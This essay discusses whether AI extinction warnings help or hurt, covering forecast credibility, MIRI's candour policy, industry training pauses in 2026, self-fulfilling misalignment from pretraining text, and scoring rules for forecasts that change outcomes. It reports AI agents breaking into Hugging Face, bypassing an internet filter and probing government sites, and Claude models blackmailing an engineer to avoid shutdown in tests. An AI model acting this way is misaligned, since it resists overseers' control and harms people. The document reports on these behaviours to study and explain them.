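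Repeatedly predicting certain doom also erodes trust quickly. Suppose a listener thinks a prophet is equally likely to be reliable, meaning that 90% of the disasters he calls certain occur, or unreliable, meaning that only 10% do. After one predicted disaster fails to occur, the listener should put the chance that he is reliable at 10%, and after a second, at about 1%. A forecaster who announces a 10% risk loses much less trust. If the listener thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, and no disaster occurs, confidence in her forecast falls only from 50% to about 48%. These calculations assume that nobody heeded the warnings, which listeners often cannot check.

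False alarms can also do harm when people believe them. Alexander gives the example of overpopulation. Fears of a disaster that never came led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and a more serious response would have been far worse. He does not conclude that people should ignore speculative risks, because officials and journalists played down Covid-19 while it was still confined to China.

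### Being effective and being honest

The best-known discussion of whether to overstate a danger comes from climate science. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said they also want to make the world better, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make simplified, dramatic statements with little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

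Critics often quoted the passage without its last line. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further. In the newsletter *APS News*, he quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor that the quotation was wrong, but only after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had been criticising the sound-bite format, which leaves no time for all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He said he had campaigned against the view that the ends justify the means.

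Schneider's defence answers the charge of lying better than the charge of leaving out doubts. A scientist who describes only the worst plausible outcome may say nothing false and still lead her audience to overestimate its probability. He proposed two remedies: metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and longer articles and books for readers who want the caveats. He admitted in Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* that the longer works rarely get adequate attention in public debate, so the public depends mostly on the metaphors. "Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which we will probably remove" conveys both urgency and uncertainty, while "Everyone dies" leaves out the uncertainty.

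Schneider also urged scientists to separate what can happen, and how likely it is, from what to do about it, which is a choice about values. If the researcher believes the risk is 20% but announces 90% because she wants a halt, she makes that choice for her audience. Some of them might accept a 20% risk for new medicines, and others might want a halt at 5%. Overstating might save lives, because an exaggerated number may reduce the risk more than an accurate one. But anyone could use the same reasoning to understate the risk for a cause he considers good.

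### MIRI on candour

MIRI has published an unusually explicit policy on this question. Duleba wrote in 2024 that its staff had rejected advice to be more diplomatic and were "simply telling the truth as we know it". She argued that someone needs to speak plainly because many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but give the public a watered-down version. She also wrote that audiences are tired of political messaging and can tell when somebody is manipulating them. Her most important reason was that only "the full unvarnished message" will bring about measures as drastic as MIRI wants.

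Mitch's rules are stricter. MIRI's writers should sound "exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants (and no more)", express their uncertainty, and avoid arguments they know to be weak. They should not ask for a long international halt as an opening bid to get a compromise. Mitch worries that readers are so used to marketing that they will look for hidden motives anyway. MIRI's 2024 strategy update is more guarded, saying only that being candid tends to be "a good default".

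These policies rest on the claim that the honest message is also the effective one. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares reports that people accuse him of trying to "worm out of" a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. He replies that diluted warnings look suspicious, and gives the example of a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, which he thinks made no sense as a response to the possible death of everyone. The governor vetoed the bill. A friend who helped to write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had not been frank enough, though he concedes that the veto fits both views. He also says that MIRI approached seven national security professionals about the book, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. The group was small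 and selected, and most of the people in AI who were asked declined to comment.

Alexander notes that AI safety campaigners who favour gradual measures also say what they believe and think their message is better public relations, which he calls a coincidence. People may be reluctant to believe that their honest opinion hurts their cause. If so, neither side's confidence is strong evidence about which message is better public relations.

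### Exaggerated or overconfident?

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "We are not exaggerating for effect" (quoted by LessWrong, an online forum). Some readers suspect that they are. A commenter on Mitch's post argues that overstated certainty damages the movement's credibility, because opponents can then mock its members as fools or accuse them of lying. He would instead say that alignment might be very hard, so nobody should build superintelligence without a sound case that it is safe. He thinks a 50% risk is alarming enough, though he later admits that some people would "roll the dice" at those odds.

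Several comments on *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending the book, make a similar point. One critic thinks the book's authors are more than 98% sure that a superintelligence built on the current path would kill everyone. He calls that unreasonable and says that more than 20% would be easy to defend and would justify many of the same conclusions. He doesn't accuse them of dishonesty and thinks they are acting reasonably given their beliefs. Another critic suspects them of defending a narrow claim, about superintelligence built directly with today's methods, while encouraging readers to accept a broader one, that everyone will die unless there is a long pause or a miracle.

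The same discussion contains better evidence of overstatement. A defender of the title says he would count some strange outcomes as death, including one in which AI turns humans into something as different from us as dogs are from wolves. He thinks this is fair because a book title has no room for caveats. His critic answers that in most futures where AI takes over, he expects some humans to stay alive in the normal sense. If the critic is right, "everyone dies" is literally false in many of the disasters the title is meant to cover. The defender's reasoning resembles Schneider's account of the sound bite, since both concern how much a short statement can hold.

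Other critics attack the evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book relies on theory and parables where its title promises evidence. They have a stake in the matter, since they were replying to people who say that their own AI work will destroy the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the argument "a daisy chain of thought experiments". These objections, if correct, show that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, not that they claim more than they believe. The *Reason* reviewer also says that Yudkowsky and Soares think research will inevitably produce superintelligence, although they write that people can still prevent it. So even a conditional warning can sound like fatalism if it is confident enough.

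### Sincere and strategic certainty

In Dupuy's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares describe one branch of an open future. They say that superintelligence would kill everyone, that nobody has built it yet, and that the situation is "not hopeless". Their argument doesn't depend on a fixed future or an ε. A high unconditional forecast, such as Yudkowsky's 99.5%, adds the expectation that governments will not take the other branch. Dupuy's prophet, by contrast, expects people to avoid the catastrophe, but he speaks of it as part of a fixed future because he thinks they would not avoid it otherwise.

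The two would therefore revise their warnings for different reasons. If researchers found that present methods reliably produce well-behaved AI, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to lower their estimate. If pollsters found that milder warnings worked better, they could change their emphasis or examples under MIRI's rules, but not their estimate. Dupuy's prophet, given the same polling, would have good reason to change what he announced, because he chose it for its effect.

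Outsiders can rarely see this difference, because MIRI believes its honest message is also the most effective one. The "death with dignity" post is a partial exception. Yudkowsky told his own supporters that survival was unattainable, which some of them found demoralising. A strategist trying to rouse them is unlikely to have chosen those words, which is some evidence that he meant them. But Alexander found MIRI "kind of cagey" about its own probability of extinction, which he guessed was between 95% and 99%, and this caginess seems inconsistent with a policy of candour.

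The difference would be clearer if a warning worked. After an international halt, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the risk had fallen to a few per cent and would rise again if the halt ended. Comparing the two risks would justify keeping the halt, as it did for the president who compared 5% with 80%. Dupuy doubts that such comparisons can hold people's attention for decades, so his prophet can never announce that the danger has passed.

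## What AI extinction warnings have changed so far

No government has agreed to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, so nobody can point to a catastrophe that a warning has prevented. Warnings may still have lowered the risk by making companies and governments more careful, or raised it by drawing people into a race or giving AI systems bad examples to copy. The clearest signs of care date from 2026, when leading AI companies paused some of their training and asked for rules. But alarming incidents happened in the same few months as alarming forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much the forecasts influenced the companies.

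### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the agents were probably its own. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He added that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, though people were already discussing "pacing the frontier", also the title of a July open letter.

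In September the forecasts drew more attention than the incidents. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views on X by the 9th. Three days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). The only step Anthropic promised to take on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026). Coxon's post, the Hugging Face break-in or Amodei's long-standing worries could have prompted the essay. He had given his 25% estimate the year before.

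Later that month OpenAI paused training again. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to an agent that got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, an incident triggered the pause. The pause was too short to stop new products. By late November OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*.

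Incidents therefore explain the timing of OpenAI's pause, but the warnings may help explain why it paused at all. Companies in other industries suffer break-ins without halting product development. OpenAI's staff may have taken the July attack more seriously because people had warned them for years that AI systems would slip out of control. Fear of lawsuits or regulators could also explain the reaction. These causes are hard to separate because no AI company has suffered a similar incident without having heard the warnings.

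Anthropic's delay in November looks more like a response to forecasts. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he insisted that no safety incident had caused the delay. He wanted the next model to meet a higher standard of safety than Anthropic could then guarantee, and said he would extend the pause if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

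A six-week delay at one company would do little by itself to prevent a catastrophe years away, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects would continue and make up some of the lost time. The safeguards matter more. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic also repaired over 18,000 security weaknesses and began to train sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal. Better security might also make it harder for a model to escape, but it does not improve the model's aims.

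Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for the announcement, which came eleven days after its stock-market listing raised $81.3 billion. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, suggests that a slower race might please shareholders. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went to running models for paying customers. Much of the rest paid for training and research, which would cost less in a slowdown. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news in 2025 that it would be in the interest of companies a few months behind the leader to "raise all this fuss about safety". That explanation fits Anthropic less well, since Világgazdaság treats the delay as a possible threat to the company's technological lead.

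A delay that suits investors can still reduce the risk. But even if Amodei acted only from fear of catastrophe, he may have come to that fear on his own, and he might have ordered the same delay if Coxon had never posted and Yudkowsky had never published.

Some proposals followed progress in AI rather than a forecast or an accident. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies coordinate a slowdown by tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI published its own record and asked other companies to do the same. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, relates the proposal to two events that had unsettled many people in the industry: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. But a mathematical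 proof alarms mainly people who already think that very capable AI could be dangerous, and they may have got that idea from the extinction warnings.

### The response in Washington

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Amodei wanted Congress to act because, he argued, only a law would make every company comply. He asked for measures including risk assessments before each training run and a regulator that could ban the release of a dangerous model.

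The American government had not gone that far. In August, Siegler mentioned a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits how powerful a system a company may build, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would ban most large training runs.

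On the day of the signing, Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). He had heard the warnings, including some from the executives who signed the accord, and accepted a form of supervision but refused to slow down. If the chance of extinction depends mostly on whether someone builds a superintelligence, the accord will have reduced it very little.

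By early September, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", Axios reported. thezvi noted another call for action from senators in November. Sanders's briefing came a week after Coxon's post, so a forecast may have increased attendance, but so may the Hugging Face attack, which was also recent. Neither the proposed ban nor the briefing restrains any company unless Congress passes a law.

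### A staged warning that changed something

Researchers can also stage an incident to make a forecast vivid. In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models in fictional workplaces and found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

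Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials in one test. It is unclear whether this finding moved many policymakers, but Anthropic did change its own models. In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail on the same test. This is close to a small self-defeating prophecy, since a prediction in 2025 that the next Claude models would blackmail people in this test would have been wrong because Anthropic acted on the finding.

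The publicity may not have caused the improvement, since Anthropic had found the problem while assessing Claude 4 during training and could have fixed its models without telling anyone. Some of the improvement also came from training Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas that closely resembled the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic admits that its checks cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude. A warning can therefore prevent the specific behaviour it describes while leaving much of the underlying danger in place.

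### What frightening messages do to opinion

The view count on Coxon's post does not show how many readers believed him. Researchers can measure a message's effect by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's answers with those of people who saw something else.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in *PNAS*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its effects on society today or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

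This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. It is weaker evidence on whether warnings can bring about a halt. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry after people had read headlines, but did not test whether the worry lasted or whether it would persist after people heard an argument about jobs or competition with China.

A much larger study of climate messages gives some idea of how far worry leads to action. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a message meant to frighten people, and it did the most to increase sharing of information about climate change, by 12.1%. Other interventions did best on the remaining measures, but their effects were small. Making climate change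 feel closer strengthened belief in it by 2.3%, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. No intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that earned real trees for planting, and several made them do less. The effects were largely confined to people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

If people react to warnings about AI in the same way, frightening posts will spread widely without producing much support for a treaty. Coxon's post is at least consistent with that. But most participants in the climate study had heard about climate change for years, whereas Axios describes millions of people discovering in September 2026 that AI researchers calculate the odds of extinction. People without a settled view may change their minds more easily. Supporting a halt also takes less effort than the tree task, since the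 public would only have to vote for politicians who favour one.

How people take a warning depends on who gives it. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's remark about a risk above 10% as a communications blunder or as "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Capital Brief's opinion article *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* points out that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. It criticizes such leaders for now seeming baffled when the public takes them at their word. A warning from someone who sells the product may persuade people that the danger is real, that the company is dishonest, or both, and these beliefs could lead to quite different policies.

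Public hostility to AI may slow its development for reasons unrelated to extinction. Axios reports that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became part of the debate. If voters angry about their electricity bills stopped companies from building the data centres that a superintelligence would need, they might prevent extinction, but the warnings would not have caused it.

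### Did the warnings start the race?

Warnings may also have raised the risk. The philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres argues in *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (Salon, 2024) that nobody has done more than the "doomers" to accelerate the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. Torres's evidence is mainly about personal connections and funding. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. After the summit Hassabis asked Peter Thiel, another of its founders, for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million.

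Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of this century. He invested early in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round that helped Anthropic get started. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and joked that he might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Torres accepts that Altman was partly teasing, but also cites a *New York Times* report that Yudkowsky and his writings played key roles in creating both OpenAI and DeepMind.

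These connections show that people who warned about AGI helped to build the industry. It is less certain that the warnings themselves did. Thiel met Hassabis through a conference that promoted AGI as well as warning about its dangers, and a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001 invited discussion of "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI begins to redesign itself very quickly. In these cases enthusiasm for AGI may have mattered more than fear of it.

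OpenAI's founding is a better example of how extinction warnings may have increased the danger. In 2015, the year he co-founded the company, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Torres thinks many worried founders reasoned that someone was bound to build AGI eventually, so it had better be them. If so, they may have brought the danger closer by acting on the warning. Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

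The people who warned of extinction more plausibly affected when the AI race began and who led it than whether it happened. Torres suggests that without the doomers there would probably be no race, but that is difficult to believe given how useful the technology has turned out to be. Search companies, advertisers and governments all had reasons to want better AI regardless. An earlier start would raise the risk, because it leaves less time to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence. On the other hand, worried founders may have made their companies more careful than others would have been in their place, and Amodei's decision to delay a training run is some evidence of this. Nobody has measured either effect, so the net result is unknown.

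Kokotajlo's defence of *AI 2027* is that companies would find another excuse to race without it. That defence works less well for the early warnings, since some of the companies did not yet exist. According to jasmi.news, critics also say that *AI 2027* obscures people's power to change course and makes doom seem inevitable. Kokotajlo replied that his team presents the scenario as one branch among many, and that it was writing two more, in which people adopt the team's recommendations. Readers who think the outcome is still open have less reason to join a race on the grounds that nobody can stop it.

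Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to the people who helped cause the problem, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. Their role in causing the problem is a good reason to seek guidance from others, but the danger they warn about may still be real.

### Stories of AI takeover as training data

A warning could also change the AI systems themselves. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict how a text continues. In post-training, its makers then train it to act as a helpful assistant and solve problems. If the pretraining text is full of AIs that deceive people and seize power, a model acting as an AI assistant might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. By Biggs's test, a warning would fulfil itself in this way only if the AI would have behaved better without such texts.

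Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a small model from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human minds, which together made up about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The team then gave each model thousands of questions that offered a choice between a safe action and a harmful one. Some questions described situations similar to those in the invented documents, while others, taken from a textbook, did not.

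| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations the documents covered | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text without AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that what people write about AI makes models worse. The filter removed science fiction and general discussion of AI as well as extinction warnings, so the result does not isolate the effect of the warnings. One reader who replied to the *Alignment Pretraining* post on LessWrong guessed that models trained without such text would behave better at first but worse in indirect ways.

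The third row suggests that any single warning matters very little. The added stories of AIs misbehaving came to about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to about 42,000 books of 100,000 words each. They raised the model's rate of harmful choices by six points in the situations the stories covered and not at all in the others. A famous warning has more influence than a single book, because thousands of articles repeat it, but it is still a small part of a model's training data.

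Post-training reduced most of these differences but did not remove them. When the team also instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good AIs. The model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. Stories about bad AIs did have a lasting effect when the team added them late in training. The team warns that its models are far less capable than the best current ones and that questions with two answers are a crude test. It also lacked the resources to repeat each training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

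In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They gave one copy 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third none. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. On questions like those Tice and colleagues had used, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both copies that had read documents behaved at least as well as the third, and the one that had read about bad AIs sometimes did best. When the models acted as agents, the copies did not differ consistently. Reading about misbehaviour may have made it more noticeable to the model, so that later training corrected it more efficiently, but the researchers say they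 have no good explanation.

Anthropic's research supports the hypothesis more strongly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 had blackmailed people in the workplace test. They concluded that its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when it had to act as an agent, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In one test, Claude behaved much worse when the researchers gave the AI character a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later stages of training.

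On X, Anthropic went further, writing that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. The experiments do not establish that, because good stories could correct behaviour that had another cause. The evidence that Claude fell back on its pretraining is stronger than the evidence about which texts were to blame.

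The results from the two companies may be compatible. OpenAI's researchers used short invented scenarios and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic used documents that explain the reasons for good behaviour, then added training aimed at preventing harm. Documents used early in training may therefore affect a model more when later training reinforces them, and have little effect when later training rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems.

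Kokotajlo thinks the worry that warnings could corrupt AIs reflects more on AI companies than on people who write warnings. In his interview with jasmi.news, he compared the situation to a Moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. Likewise, a company should remove *AI 2027* from its training data if the story could make an AI seize power, but it should not trust an AI that a story could corrupt so easily.

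His organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives a longer reply in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does, and will matter even more as companies use more computing power for it. Claude 4, for example, mostly behaved like a helpful assistant, not the Terminator. The article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude cheats on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but simple post-training removed almost all of the effect.

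OpenAI's results support this argument, but the blackmail tests weaken it. In those tests, Claude 4 resorted to blackmail when it acted as an agent, and Anthropic later attributed much of this behavior to pretraining. Post-training can make a model behave well in ordinary conversations but leave its habits from pretraining intact in situations that post-training did not cover, such as being in a position to take over the world.

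The article's other arguments have held up better. It argues that one more scenario makes little difference, which the experiment by Tice and colleagues supports. It also argues that if bad stories make AI worse, companies can filter them out or add good ones, which is more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing the danger. Tice and colleagues found that adding good stories worked much better than filtering, that most of the benefit remained when they added the stories only near the end of training, and that scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

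## Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

Weather forecasters can judge their accuracy by comparing the probabilities they announced with the weather that followed. The usual scoring methods work badly when the forecast changes the outcome, as a warning about AI might. They can reward a forecaster for announcing the wrong probability, and sometimes for making a catastrophe more likely.

### The Brier score

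The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known method for grading forecasts in 1950. A forecaster who announces a probability p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If she announces a 70% chance of rain, her penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

If she really believes 70%, she expects an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 90% to sound more decisive would raise the average to 0.25, and every other number would also cost her more than 70%. In general, when the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

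(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the square of her error, which is zero only if she announces q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50% and zero when q is 0% or 100%. She cannot change the weather, so she cannot change the second term, and she does best by announcing what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

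Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the announcement and the outcome, so that announcing a 70% chance of rain brought a penalty of 0.3 if it rained and 0.7 if it stayed dry. A forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 from announcing 70% and only 0.30 from announcing 100%, so she should always claim to be certain. Besides the Brier score, the main proper rule is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone who announces 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

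Even a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster's reward is the score itself. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that most real contests rank forecasters and give prizes only to those at the top. Someone who has to beat a thousand rivals may do better by reporting extreme probabilities and hoping to get lucky.

The argument for honesty also assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the event. Boeken and colleagues quote a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. But someone who publishes a warning about extinction hopes the warning will help prevent it.

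### How influence distorts the score

Take the earlier response function f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, under which a more alarming announcement lowers the real risk and 40% is the accurate announcement. The true probability is now f(p), so the expected Brier penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p².

This is lowest when p is 42.5%, which brings the real risk down to 38.75%.

| Announced risk | Real risk | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
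|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24000 | 0.24000 |
| 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.09000 | 0.21000 | 0.30000 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.81000 | 0.09000 | 0.90000 |

If the forecaster exaggerates slightly, she moves the risk away from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. Her penalty for a small error is slight because it grows with the square of the error, while the gain in predictability grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration.

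In this example the distortion is small and makes people a little safer, but when the risk is above 50%, it makes them less safe. Suppose f(p) = 0.9 − 0.2p, so the accurate announcement is 75%. The Brier score is then best at about 71%, which leaves a real risk of nearly 76%. The forecaster scores better by reassuring people, because that makes extinction more likely and therefore easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a paper about AI systems that make predictions, mentions the extreme case that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

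A forecaster can also get nearly the same score whether her announcement leads to safety or disaster. In the earlier threshold example, leaders agree to a halt only if the announced risk exceeds 50%. If the forecaster announces 50%, they do nothing, the risk is 80%, and she expects a penalty of 0.25. If she announces 51%, they halt, the risk falls to 5%, and she expects a penalty of 0.26. She therefore expects a slightly better score for the announcement that leads to the higher risk.

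### Audits and better scoring rules

A grader might try to deter such manipulation by auditing the forecaster. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses audits that fine a forecaster if they catch her, which is more likely the further her announcement is from the truth. In one of his models, the event's probability drifts towards the announcement, as in a bank run. In the other, an extreme announcement pulls the probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain.

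Chan proves that in both models, no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting optimal, however large the fine, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose the true probability starts at 70% and moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. Without audits, she gets the best expected Brier score by announcing about 77%. A heavy fine can bring the best announcement below 71%, but never to 70%, because a very small lie is very unlikely to fail an audit.

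Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary and keep the audits. She then gains nothing by moving the probability and minimises her expected fine by being honest. But he admits that this kind of audit requires knowledge of the true probability, which nobody has for extinction. An auditor could still compare a forecaster's public p(doom) with the figure she gives colleagues in private, which might expose a lie but not a sincere mistake.

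Unlike Oesterheld and colleagues, Chan counts a forecast as honest if it matches the probability before the announcement. In the main example that would be 60%, although announcing 60% cuts the real risk to 30%. He acknowledges that it is unclear what should count as manipulation when a forecaster changes the probability whatever she says.

Oesterheld and colleagues treat the accurate announcement, the fixed point, as the honest one, and prove that the problem is general. For every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function for which that probability is the only accurate announcement but another announcement scores better. This holds even if changing the announcement always changes the risk by a smaller amount. They also show that such cases are typical. If the scoring rule is smooth, and a smooth response function is drawn at random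 without favouring particular values, the chance that the best-scoring announcement is accurate is zero, leaving aside announcements of exactly 0% or 100%.

For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error in the best-scoring announcement is the strength of the forecaster's influence multiplied by the announcement's distance from 50%, unless the announcement is 0% or 100%. The forecaster in the main example has an influence of 0.5 and announces a figure 7.5 points from 50%, so the error is 3.75 points. For a forecaster whose influence is 0.01, the best-scoring announcement would misstate a risk of about 59% by less than a tenth of a point. The error is therefore negligible for most people who state a p(doom).

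A better scoring rule can shrink the error further. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if there are only two possible outcomes and the grader knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper scoring rule will bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as the grader likes. However, any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In their illustration, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents near one half. An AI system trained under such a rule might learn to predict well only at the probabilities where accuracy earns a large reward.

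No proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors when there are three or more outcomes. Extinction and survival are two outcomes, but Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse and tyranny. A grader who wanted separate probabilities for extinction, other existential catastrophes and neither would be scoring three outcomes.

The Brier score also cannot reliably identify the best of several accurate forecasts. In the earlier bank example, the accurate predictions of 10% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.09.

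### Lying about the option not taken

Publishing one forecast for a halt and another for no halt can make an accurate forecast possible, but it gives the forecaster a new way to improve her score. Boeken and colleagues give the example of two roads. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam there. Everyone then takes Route B, where her forecast is accurate, and nobody finds out she was wrong about Route A.

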